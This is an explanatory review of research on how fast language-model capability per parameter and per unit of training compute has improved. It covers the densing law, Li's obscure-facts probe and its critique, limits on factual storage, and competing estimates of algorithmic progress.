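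*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses data from thousands of open models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of training compute. On four of six tests, including BBH and MMLU-Pro, a curve fitted to models from one period still predicted this score in the next. Scores at a given level of compute rose only in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, instruction-following. BBH is also one of the densing law's five tests, so extra compute probably explains part of the growth that the law describes on BBH.

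But their curves probably don't account for the gains from long reasoning. They give 42% as the attainable score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, for 10^24 operations. Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 scored 70.7% on the Diamond subset of that test, although its pretraining took only about 7 × 10^23 operations by the 6 × N × D rule.

Contamination is harder to rule out. Xiao and colleagues tested only base models, because post-training data can resemble the benchmark questions. But many developers now mix such data into pretraining, which the team admit makes their estimates inaccurate. They also preferred scores that developers had reported for their own models. Training text has come to look more like exams over time, as Microsoft's Phi models show, and some of those are in the sample. In the team's estimates, this trend would look the same as rising density.

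Another weakness is that the law follows only the densest model at each date. A line of records can never go down, so the good fit (an R² of 0.91, where 1 is perfect) is less impressive than it sounds. A single model tuned to the tests can also set the record. Random error is a smaller problem, because if each density were off by a typical factor of 1.5, choosing the best of 25 models rather than the best of 5 would raise the record by a factor of about 1.4 with no real progress, whereas the law puts growth at more than a hundredfold in two years. Ordinary models can also be far below the record. Llama-3.1-405B was among the best open models but far from the densest, and most of the pruned or distilled models that the team checked were less dense than the models they came from.

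Comparisons from outside the team suggest a slower rate than a doubling every 3.5 months. Qwen3's base models roughly matched models twice their size from seven months earlier, while the law predicts they would match models four times their size. A common illustration of the law is that a 7-billion-parameter model of 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model of 2023 on MMLU, but a tenfold gain in about three years is a doubling every 11 months. At 3.5 months per doubling, a model with 56 million parameters should match the 70-billion-parameter one. Both comparisons are rough, but a doubling every 3.5 months is probably too fast as a general rate, though the direction of the trend is not in doubt.

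### A test of obscure facts

The illustration with the two MMLU scores comes from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), which challenges the law on different grounds. Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, argues that reasoning can be packed into fewer parameters but arbitrary facts can't. He wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. Some ask for the capital of a country, and others for the year a little-known university opened or the research field of a rarely cited computer scientist. Li used six models of increasing size to set the levels. For example, a question belongs to the third level if the third model answers it and the second doesn't.

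The first version of the paper, from April 2026, compared scores with parameter counts for 89 open models. A revised version covers 93 models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rise almost linearly with the logarithm of parameter count (R² = 0.91), gaining about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict the score better than active parameters do. A developer can therefore add knowledge without increasing the computation per token, though the model will need more memory.

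To test the densing law, Li added release dates for 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026. If density on these questions doubled every 3.5 months, models of a given size should gain about 1.3 points a month. They gained 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. The top of that interval corresponds to a doubling every 14 months, which leaves room for slow improvement but not for anything near the law's rate. On the same fitted line, a model with 30 billion parameters scores about 24 points below one with a trillion. Models of the smaller size would need about 15 years to catch up at 0.13 points a month, or six years at 0.33.

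Li also collected the scores that developers had published for four standard tests, and estimated how much they rose each month among models of the same size:

| Test | Models | Points gained per month at the same size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's obscure facts | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 10 | 0.03 |

This is the best available check of the law on models released up to mid-2026. Scores at a given size are still rising on questions that require some reasoning, most of all on GPQA Diamond. But the figures don't give a doubling time, because Li doesn't work out how much doubling a model's size raises its score on each test. Part of the GPQA gain must also come from models writing much longer answers, which takes more inference compute. For this reason, Xiao and colleagues suggest that a future version of density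 should count inference compute instead of parameters.

Sturb and LawrenceC reran the first version of Li's analysis and called its central idea "largely sound but overstated". R² ranged from 0.78 to 0.92, depending on how they scored the answers. Li's paper said that wrong answers could push a model's score on a level below zero, but the code stopped at zero, which inflated the scores of small models that guess a lot. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of the questions about researchers, because many researchers share a name. Li had used the fitted line to estimate the sizes of models whose developers don't disclose them, and put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. After the corrections, the same method gave 1.5 trillion.

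Li conceded most of this in a reply under the post and explained that AI agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days. The revised version leaves out 89 faulty questions and no longer penalises wrong answers. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15 trillion.

The finding about time held up much better. Sturb and LawrenceC controlled for developer and model family, removed the reasoning variants and the open models that had set the difficulty levels, and scored the answers both ways. The law's predicted rate did not hold in any of these tests. Newer models refuse to answer more often, but this growing caution can't easily explain the result. Refusals lower scores in the revised version, but the first version penalised wrong answers, which rewards refusal, and the trend there was −0.10 points a month.

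Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller model had answered them and a larger one had not, which makes the link between score and size look tighter than it is. SimpleQA, which Li didn't write, shows the same flat trend, although with only ten models.

Li says all this falsifies the densing law. Sturb and LawrenceC disagree, because the law was never meant to cover the recall of obscure facts. They are right that a failure on founding years doesn't necessarily refute a law fitted mostly to logic, mathematics and programming. But Xiao and colleagues call MMLU "knowledge-intensive" and report the same growth rate for MMLU alone, so they did apply the law to one kind of knowledge. MMLU probably differs because it tests textbook knowledge, which appears so often in training text that even a small model retains it.

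### How much a parameter can store

A counting argument in *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) explains why arbitrary facts are so stubborn. If a model has W parameters and each takes up b bits, the model has at most 2^(bW) possible settings. Suppose it must learn the answers to K questions, each with V equally plausible answers that nothing else in its training helps to predict. There are V^K possible answer sheets, and each requires a different setting, so

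2^(bW) ≥ V^K, and therefore W ≥ K × log₂(V) / b

Li estimates that an institution's founding year has about 500 plausible values, so storing it takes about 9 bits. A model with 8-bit parameters therefore needs at least 1.1 parameters for each founding year it stores, however good its training is. This limit doesn't apply to reasoning, because a model can use one method to solve any number of problems, as when it learns to add instead of storing every sum.

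Trained models store less information than their parameters could hold. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on synthetic facts and found that they stored at most 2 bits per parameter, even with each parameter compressed to 8 bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured 3.6 bits using random data in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), and a similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8. The figure depends on the set-up. But if 2 bits is right, better training can improve factual storage at most fourfold, because an 8-bit parameter can't hold more than 8 bits. At the densing law's pace, models would reach that limit in seven months.

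At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which *Physics of Language Models* estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined contain. Real models of that size know far less, partly because they see many facts too rarely. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model must see each fact 1,000 times to store 2 bits per parameter, and that 100 times gives only 1 bit. It also cites a 2024 estimate, based on experiments with 50 to 200 passes, that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise Wikidata, a public database of facts. Another reason, according to *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026), is that language, reasoning and other structured knowledge take up most of the capacity and leave very little for random facts.

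Developers therefore have some room to improve small models' factual recall. Li found that models recognised the names of prominent institutions and places 73% of the time but their founding years only 47% of the time, presumably because text about a famous bridge rarely mentions when it opened. Rewriting training text to repeat such details should help a model retain them, though each fact learned this way uses capacity that could have stored another.

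Basareh and colleagues themselves dispute that storage must grow in proportion to the number of facts. They trained small one-layer models for up to 40,000 passes, far longer than earlier studies, and looked for the narrowest model that could memorise a given set perfectly. For sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. This doesn't avoid the limit, because their models also have a table with an entry for every person, place or thing, and that table grew along with the facts. The counting argument applies to all the parameters together, including the table. Longer training may well raise the number of bits per parameter, but it can't remove the limit.

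### What compresses, and what a model can look up

The clearest controlled evidence that reasoning and factual knowledge depend differently on parameter count comes from looped models, which pass each token through the same layers several times. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) trained looped and ordinary models with 1 to 40 million parameters on invented biographies. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter, so looping did not let a model store more facts.

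The paper then tested arithmetic expressions that the models had to solve without writing out any steps. On the hardest expressions, an ordinary two-layer model got 7.5% right, and the same model looped six times got 78.0%. An ordinary twelve-layer model, which uses as much computation as the looped one but has six times as many layers to store, got 34.8%.

The advantage carries over to larger models. A looped model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 71.6% on a set of olympiad problems, while Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter model scored 73.2%. The looped model needs less memory, but it runs its layers four times, so it does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 5.6 billion parameters.

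The ability to solve mathematics, logic and short programming problems compresses well, at least down to a few billion parameters. Below that size even good training fails, as it did for the smallest Qwen3 model. Textbook knowledge compresses more slowly, and rare facts hardly at all. Long programming projects probably fall in between, because they require both reasoning and remembering details of particular software libraries.

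Longer reasoning hardly helps with rare facts. Li tested 30 pairs of models with and without it, and found that it added 2.3 points on average. It helped most with moderately obscure questions, where a model may have partly learned the answer, and not at all with the most obscure.

However, a model can look up facts that its parameters don't store. *KARLA* (2026) trains models to draw facts from an outside knowledge base and cites theoretical work showing that lookup beats memorisation when a model's capacity is limited. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) trains a small model to hold common knowledge and puts rare knowledge in large memory banks outside it. With these banks, small models matched ordinary ones with twice as many parameters. This gain is useful but equals only one doubling of density, and the banks need storage.

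Search should work best when a question names the thing to look up, such as a founding year. It helps less when the model must know a fact exists to think of searching for it, as when an obscure theorem would solve a problem. Small models are also weak at this kind of tool use, as the comparison of o1 and the Qwen model showed.

A small model may also fail to detect that it needs to search. When Google's smaller Gemma models failed one of Li's hard questions, they gave a confident wrong answer 89% to 97% of the time and otherwise answered that they didn't know. A developer can avoid this by having the model search before every factual answer, but that slows the model down and makes its answers depend on the quality of the search results.

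## How fast the training compute for a given capability falls

Researchers track training compute to see who can afford to build a capability, since the fall in parameter counts doesn't show this. For language models, published estimates of the fall in training compute needed for a given capability range from threefold to sixtyfold each year. Much of this spread is error, but some of it arises because the estimates measure two different things.

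### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model has already shown. Frontier progress is the increase, due to better methods, in the best capability attainable with a given amount of compute. It can also be measured in compute, by estimating how much the old methods would have needed to reach the new best score.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a model's score when methods stay the same. A leader trains a model with 10^25 operations, and it scores 60. A year later, two things happen:

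- A follower reaches 60 with 5 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth of what the leader used. Catch-up progress is 20-fold a year.
- The leader trains a new model, again with 10^25 operations, and it scores 65. The old methods would have needed half of a tenfold step more, or 3.2 × 10^25 operations. Frontier progress is about 3-fold a year.

If the new methods had helped both developers equally, the leader would have scored 73. But the follower could train on the leader's outputs, while the leader had no better model to copy. The follower also knew that a score of 60 was possible, and perhaps roughly how the leader had reached it. New methods can also help the leader more than the follower, because some help only when training compute is large, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues.

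Catch-up progress is easier to measure than frontier progress because measuring it requires only release dates, scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how well old methods would have done with far more compute. Developers rarely run that experiment, so researchers have to estimate the result with scaling laws.

### The first measurement

The first careful measurement of this kind in modern AI was in image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used as its baseline AlexNet, the 2012 program that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the images in a standard test. Hernandez and Brown trained a series of later networks and counted the operations each one used to reach that accuracy.

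By 2019 the number of training operations needed had fallen by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months, or falling 1.7-fold a year. The most efficient network needed 22 times fewer passes over the training images and half as many operations per pass. Training compute for machine translation fell faster, by a factor of 61 in three years, or about 4-fold a year.

These results depend heavily on small decisions. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. The choice of target matters even more. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that the estimated pace can vary about tenfold depending on the test and score chosen. Early networks can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so later methods appear to have saved little. A hard target may be almost out of reach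 for early networks at any scale, which makes the saving look very large.

The method also misses the progress that first made a capability possible, because counting starts with the first system to succeed. Hernandez and Brown suggest that an earlier game-playing program could easily have needed 1,000 times more compute to play Go as well as AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's top players. Because the method leaves out such gains, they thought 44-fold might strongly understate progress in image recognition.

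### A halving every eight months

The most cited figure for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The team collected results for more than 200 models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on how well they predict text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. They then added time to the Chinchilla formula:

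L = E + A/(N × e^(g₁t))^α + B/(D × e^(g₂t))^β

Because methods improve, a model with N parameters trained on D tokens performs as if it had N × e^(g₁t) parameters and D × e^(g₂t) tokens, where t is the number of years since a reference date. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so "effective compute" grows at the rate g₁ + g₂ even if N and D stay fixed. The compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (g₁ + g₂) years. The fit gave a halving time of about 8 months, so g₁ + g₂ is about 1.04 and the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.04, or about 2.8, each year. Later writers usually round this to 3.

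The formula applies the same improvement to models of every size, so it makes catch-up and frontier progress equal by assumption. It also covers only pretraining, so it leaves out other gains, such as those from teaching a model to reason.

The uncertainty is larger than many citations suggest. The preprint gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, or a 1.8- to 5.3-fold fall a year. The version in the NeurIPS conference proceedings gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5- to 64-fold. The team got the wider interval by pooling results from all the statistical models they tried. Their preferred model alone gave a median of 6.1 months, with a range of 3.3 to 11.3. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, since there is little reason to be sure of any one model.

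Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total 22,000-fold saving in training compute, but the data include no direct example of even a 10,000-fold saving. Ho and colleagues warn that their work is not compelling evidence that extremely small models using every modern method can match much larger ones.

### The correlation problem

Whitfill (2025) raises a deeper objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. But some have better methods than others, and developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. The fit can therefore confuse the effect of scale with the effect of better methods.

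The error can go in either direction. If the best developers also use the most data, the fit attributes some of their skill to data, and the estimate of progress in methods is too low. If good methods let developers use less data, the fit underestimates the value of data, and the estimate of progress is too high. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true improvement of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between skill and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

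One piece of evidence suggests the published rate is too fast. In experiments that vary the data and keep the methods fixed, β is about 0.37, so doubling the data cuts the data penalty by 23%. In Ho and colleagues' fit, β is about 0.04, which means a cut of under 3%. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so a β nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. If the same error applied to all the compute savings, a halving time of 8 months would become 6 years.

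Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The original paper attributed the difference to the scale of the models in its data. A halving time of 6 years is also hard to reconcile with the direct comparisons below. But Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 paper, later called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

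### A common scale for many tests

Text prediction is also a poor guide to what people want from a model. A later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to place 179 models on one scale of capability, based on 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. The best models' scores on this scale rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

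To separate compute from methods, they assumed that

C = k × log(F) + b

A model's capability can be modeled as C = k log(F) + b, where F is its training compute, log is the natural logarithm, k is the capability gained per unit increase in log(F) when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with log(F) lower by Δb/k, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

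Everything then depends on k. To measure it, one needs models of different sizes that share the same training recipe, and the team had enough data on only three such families, all from Meta, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. The individual families disagree:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Rise in b per year | Yearly fall in compute | 95% interval |
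|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A small error in k has a large effect because k enters the calculation twice. If k is lower, better methods must explain more of the improvement, so Δb is higher, and Δb is then divided by the lower k. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. When they estimated k from all models at once, it rose to 0.22 and the yearly fall shrank to 2.7-fold. The 2.7-fold figure is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so k included some of the benefit of the methods. A plain regression on compute and release date gave a 20-fold fall, with an interval of 7 to 40.

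If b rises by 0.3 units a year and the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, better methods account for a little over half of the improvement and more compute accounts for the rest. But the estimate for the yearly rise in b ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, so better methods could account for anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all of the improvement.

In an appendix, the team measured catch-up progress without k. They took a narrow band of capability, found the first model in it, and tracked the least compute that any later model in the band had needed. Across ten bands, the compute needed fell between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. They considered this less reliable than their main method because each line is based on so few models. In their example of how badly it can go wrong, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about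 a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to a 244-million-fold fall in a year, but the example shows only that xAI had used a lot of compute for the result.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead measured capability by the length of task that a model can complete, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. They calculated how fast effective compute must have grown to explain the rise in task length, and subtracted the growth in actual compute. The result was about 3-fold a year, with an interval of 2 to 40. They too had to estimate the benefit of compute from very few models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

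### The case for a much faster rate

The highest prominent estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Its main method is the appendix method, which its inventors trusted least. Scher argued that anyone interested in catch-up should simply measure it. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. For every fifth point on the index, he tracked over time the least compute any model had used to reach that score, and fitted a line. The models date from March 2023 to September 2025.

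Tracking the least compute yet used to reach a score avoids part of Whitfill's objection, because that figure is observed and doesn't depend on an estimate of what compute is worth. It also counts everything that helps a follower, including post-training and copying from stronger models. Ho and colleagues' main analysis excluded models known to be distilled. Scher saw no reason to exclude them, because followers do have stronger models to learn from.

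Training compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line. The average across lines, weighted by how much Scher trusted each, was 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60. The difference is mostly due to the line for a score of 45. The first model in the data to reach that score was xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less compute, so that line falls 30,000-fold a year. Without it, the weighted average drops to about 25-fold, so the median is the better summary.

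GPT-4 scored 21.5, but it also counts as the first model to reach 5, 10 and 15 because the data include few weaker models from before it. An earlier model had probably already reached 5 with less compute, which would make the line for that score start too high and fall too steeply.

#### Two Qwen models

As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's models: Qwen2.5-72B, and the first release of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out about 7.5 months later. An updated version of the second model later matched o1. Alibaba has published both the parameters and the training tokens, so the 6 × N × D rule applies, with 10% added for post-training:

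1. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens. That makes 1.1 × 6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13), or 8.6 × 10^24 operations.
2. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 3.3 billion parameters for each token and trained on 36 trillion tokens. That makes 1.1 × 6 × (3.3 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^13), or 7.8 × 10^23 operations.
3. The newer model needed 11 times less compute. Over a full year, the same pace would be 11^(12/7.5), or about 46-fold.

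The newer model also scored higher when it reasoned before answering, so 46-fold understates the pace for this pair. It wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, seven times as many as the older model, but used only about a third as much arithmetic in total because each token takes so little. Reasoning doesn't explain the whole gain, because the two base models were already close.

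This is the clearest example of rapid catch-up, and it also shows why catch-up differs from frontier progress. Qwen2.5 models wrote much of the text Alibaba used to train Qwen3. The compute spent on Qwen2.5 therefore helped reduce the compute needed for Qwen3, but it isn't counted in Qwen3's total. A developer without Qwen2.5, or something like it, could not have trained the small model with 7.8 × 10^23 operations. The example is also only one pair of models, from a single, unusually efficient developer.

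#### Objections and replies

Readers raised several objections to the analysis, and Scher answered most of them publicly. One commenter argued that the result was driven by Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which were easy to catch up with because they had used a lot of compute for their ability. The pace might be different, the commenter said, for a developer trying to catch up with OpenAI or Anthropic. Scher reran the analysis without the two models, and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim but still thought the average had changed a lot given that Scher had, in effect, removed only one model.

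The same commenter said the spread of results showed that the method was unreliable. Even among the models whose compute is best known, the lines gave rates from 1.15-fold to 19,000-fold a year. Scher agreed that no particular number deserved much confidence, but pointed out that most of the lines still gave rates well above 3-fold a year, Scher's earlier estimate.

Leaked test questions and tuning to popular tests can inflate newer models' scores here too, and Scher accepted both as important limitations. Artificial Analysis had also only estimated the scores of some older models, but this made little difference. When Scher used only models released since July 2024, nearly all of which Artificial Analysis had tested itself, the median was 17-fold and the weighted average 71-fold.

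Scher and the commenter did not settle how to treat reasoning. Scher regarded it as one more improvement in methods, like a new architecture. The commenter replied that training compute is interesting as a measure of cost, and that reasoning moves some of that cost from training to use. Scher thought the cost of use too small to matter for dangerous capabilities, citing a study in which each successful cyberattack cost about $24. The commenter thought it mattered for most of the work people now pay models to do. Both are right about the cases they had in mind, but Scher's rate probably overstates how fast a capability becomes cheap overall.

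Even this critic agreed that 3-fold a year is too low for catch-up progress. After also considering the earlier literature, Scher settled on an estimate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

### A forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on September 29, 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10^24 operations of training. Scher also predicted that a year later, the model that scored 65 with the least training compute would need about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth as much, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The critical commenter predicted 3 × 10^23, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. Although they had argued at length about the method, their estimates differed by less than a factor of two.

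The date has passed, but the forecast can't be settled as written because the index has since become much harder, and a score of 65 now requires a more capable model than it did when Scher wrote. A fair test would find the model that matches DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on the current version with the least training compute. That requires training figures that many developers don't publish.

The 6 × N × D rule shows how demanding the central forecast was. To train on Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens with 1.9 × 10^23 operations, a developer would have to keep the model below 0.9 billion active parameters. It is not obvious that the impressive small models of 2026 took so little compute. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that Willison pointed to in August would have taken 5.8 × 10^24 operations, more than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took, if it is dense and Alibaba trained it on as much text as Qwen3.

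The upper end of Scher's interval is much easier to meet. A model with 3.3 billion active parameters would stay below 1.9 × 10^24 operations even with 96 trillion training tokens, and the updated Qwen3 model with that many active parameters had already scored 53 in July 2025. The true figure probably fell inside the interval, but this is a weak test because the interval spans a factor of 100.

### The estimates compared

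In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed this literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's personal best guess was that the training compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. One piece of evidence is that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU than GPT-3, which is five years older and took about as much training compute. Ho converts this difference to a fall of between 2- and 5-fold a year. That estimate is closer to a measure of frontier progress than of catch-up, and it may be too high if OpenAI trained the newer model on the outputs of stronger ones.

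Ten-fold a year is a reasonable working figure for how fast the training compute needed to catch up with an earlier model has fallen since 2023. The lower estimates mostly leave out post-training or rely on an uncertain estimate of how much compute improves performance, and the higher ones depend on a few early models that used compute inefficiently. The agreement among the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them take compute figures from the same Epoch AI database and scores from tests that developers tune their models to. Frontier progress is probably slower, perhaps 2- to 6-fold a year, but the evidence for that range is worse.

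How long a developer with a fixed training budget lags behind the leader depends a lot on the rate assumed. If a leader first reaches a capability with 10^26 operations, a developer limited to 10^24 must wait for the required compute to fall a hundredfold. This takes log(100)/log(r) years if the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, which is 4.4 years at 2.8-fold, 2 years at 10-fold and 14 months at 57-fold.

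| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Yearly fall in compute | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Catch-up in image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | Too low: misses gains made before the first success |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, pretraining only | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold (1.5 to 64) | Either way: treats all developers' methods as equal |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Length of tasks completed | to 2025 | 3-fold (2 to 40) | Either way: benefit of compute comes from two model families |
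| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Capability of leading models | to 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) | Either way: k comes from 12 Llama models |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct method | Catch-up within bands of capability | to 2025 | 10-fold (2 to 400 across bands) | Either way: few models in each band |
| Scher, data alone | Catch-up on a composite index | 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median) or 57-fold (weighted) | Too high: wasteful early models, tuning to tests, longer answers |
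| Scher, overall view | Catch-up | 2025–2026 | 20-fold (2 to 200) | Personal judgement, based partly on the row above |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | early 2026 | 10-fold (2 to 50) | Personal judgement, based on most of the rows above |

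## Where the efficiency gains come from and whether they reach small models

The training compute needed for a given capability can fall tenfold in a year without researchers inventing methods that are ten times better. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, so at that rate its methods would be about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI pointed out in a 2026 review that the two designs don't look different enough for that. Some of the gap may exist because certain methods improve efficiency more in larger training runs, so their benefit grew as developers used more compute. These methods favour developers with a lot of compute. Better training data may explain much of the rest of the gap, and it may help small models most.

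### Savings that depend on scale

The usual measure of a new method is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. Most estimates treat this factor as the same at every scale. Ho and colleagues made that assumption when they put benchmarks on a common scale, and left testing it to later work.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the efficiency gain from a new method as a function f(C). If the old method uses C operations, the new one reaches the same performance with C / f(C). When f is constant, a method that halves the compute needed for a small training run also halves it for a huge one. When f rises with C, the improvement is scale-dependent, and developers with less compute gain less from it.

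The team first ran ablations, undoing changes in a modern training recipe one at a time. Their test model was a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. For each change, they measured how much compute it saved in reaching a fixed loss.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each block of the network, not after it | 1.87 |
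| A newer algorithm for adjusting the weights (AdamW) | 1.67 |
| A newer way to mark the positions of tokens | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the size of the training steps | under 1.05 |

These gains don't multiply. When the team simultaneously undid four changes made since 2017, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, although the separate results implied 3.55 times. The modern model's total gain over an LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced, was 7.9-fold, but multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold. The team compares this to a Model T engine, which would do worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. Removing one part from a modern recipe therefore exaggerates how much that part contributed.

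Some changes were too hard to test at this size, so the team took estimates of their savings from other studies: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and at most 3-fold for better data. Even if these all multiply with the measured 7.9-fold saving, the total is only 76-fold. Ho and colleagues' 2024 trend implies a 22,000-fold saving, about 290 times as much.

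### Two changes that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. For both designs, the best loss at each level of training compute closely followed

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the loss the team assumes no model can avoid. A is 86.2 and α is 0.093 for the Transformer, compared with 39.7 and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows because its exponent, α, is larger.

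Setting the two losses equal shows that an LSTM would need compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with C operations. The gain from switching to Transformers therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. The gain was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. At the scale of 2017's models, the fitted curves imply a gain of about 77-fold.

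A Transformer with 2017-era components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so the later components give a small efficiency gain that hardly changes with scale.

The other scale-dependent change was correcting Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate how much compute a developer wastes by following the old advice. Their equation gives almost no waste at 10^19 operations, a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22, and about 18 at 10^24. The equation relies on the published Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. Nobody knows how many developers followed the old advice.

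The team takes 1.3 × 10^22 training operations as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, efficiency has risen about 3,360-fold since 2012, with a 352-fold gain from the switch to Transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold from everything else. The first two gains depend on scale. Because gains multiply, the team compares their logarithms, and by that measure these two account for 88% of the total. For training runs of 10^16 operations, the gain over the same period may have been only 20-fold.

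### How one change can look like steady progress

Suppose that every developer had switched to Transformers in 2017 and that nobody had improved anything since. The compute behind notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, according to Gundlach and colleagues, the gain over an LSTM grows by 63% a year:

| Year | Training compute, relative to 2017 | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a 2017 Transformer |
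|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 77 | 1 |
| 2019 | 17 | 205 | 1 |
| 2021 | 283 | 544 | 1 |
| 2023 | 4,750 | 1,440 | 1 |

Comparing each year's models with LSTMs would suggest that methods were improving by 63% a year, while comparing them with Transformers would show no improvement. The saving over LSTMs is real either way, but it grew only for developers whose compute budgets grew. A developer who stayed at the 2017 level of compute would still have a 77-fold gain.

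### How far to trust the reconstruction

The total varies widely between versions of the paper. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) quotes 21,400-fold from an earlier version, while Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 ICML conference gives 6,930-fold. The share due to scale-dependent changes is more stable, at close to 90% in both the abstract and the latest version.

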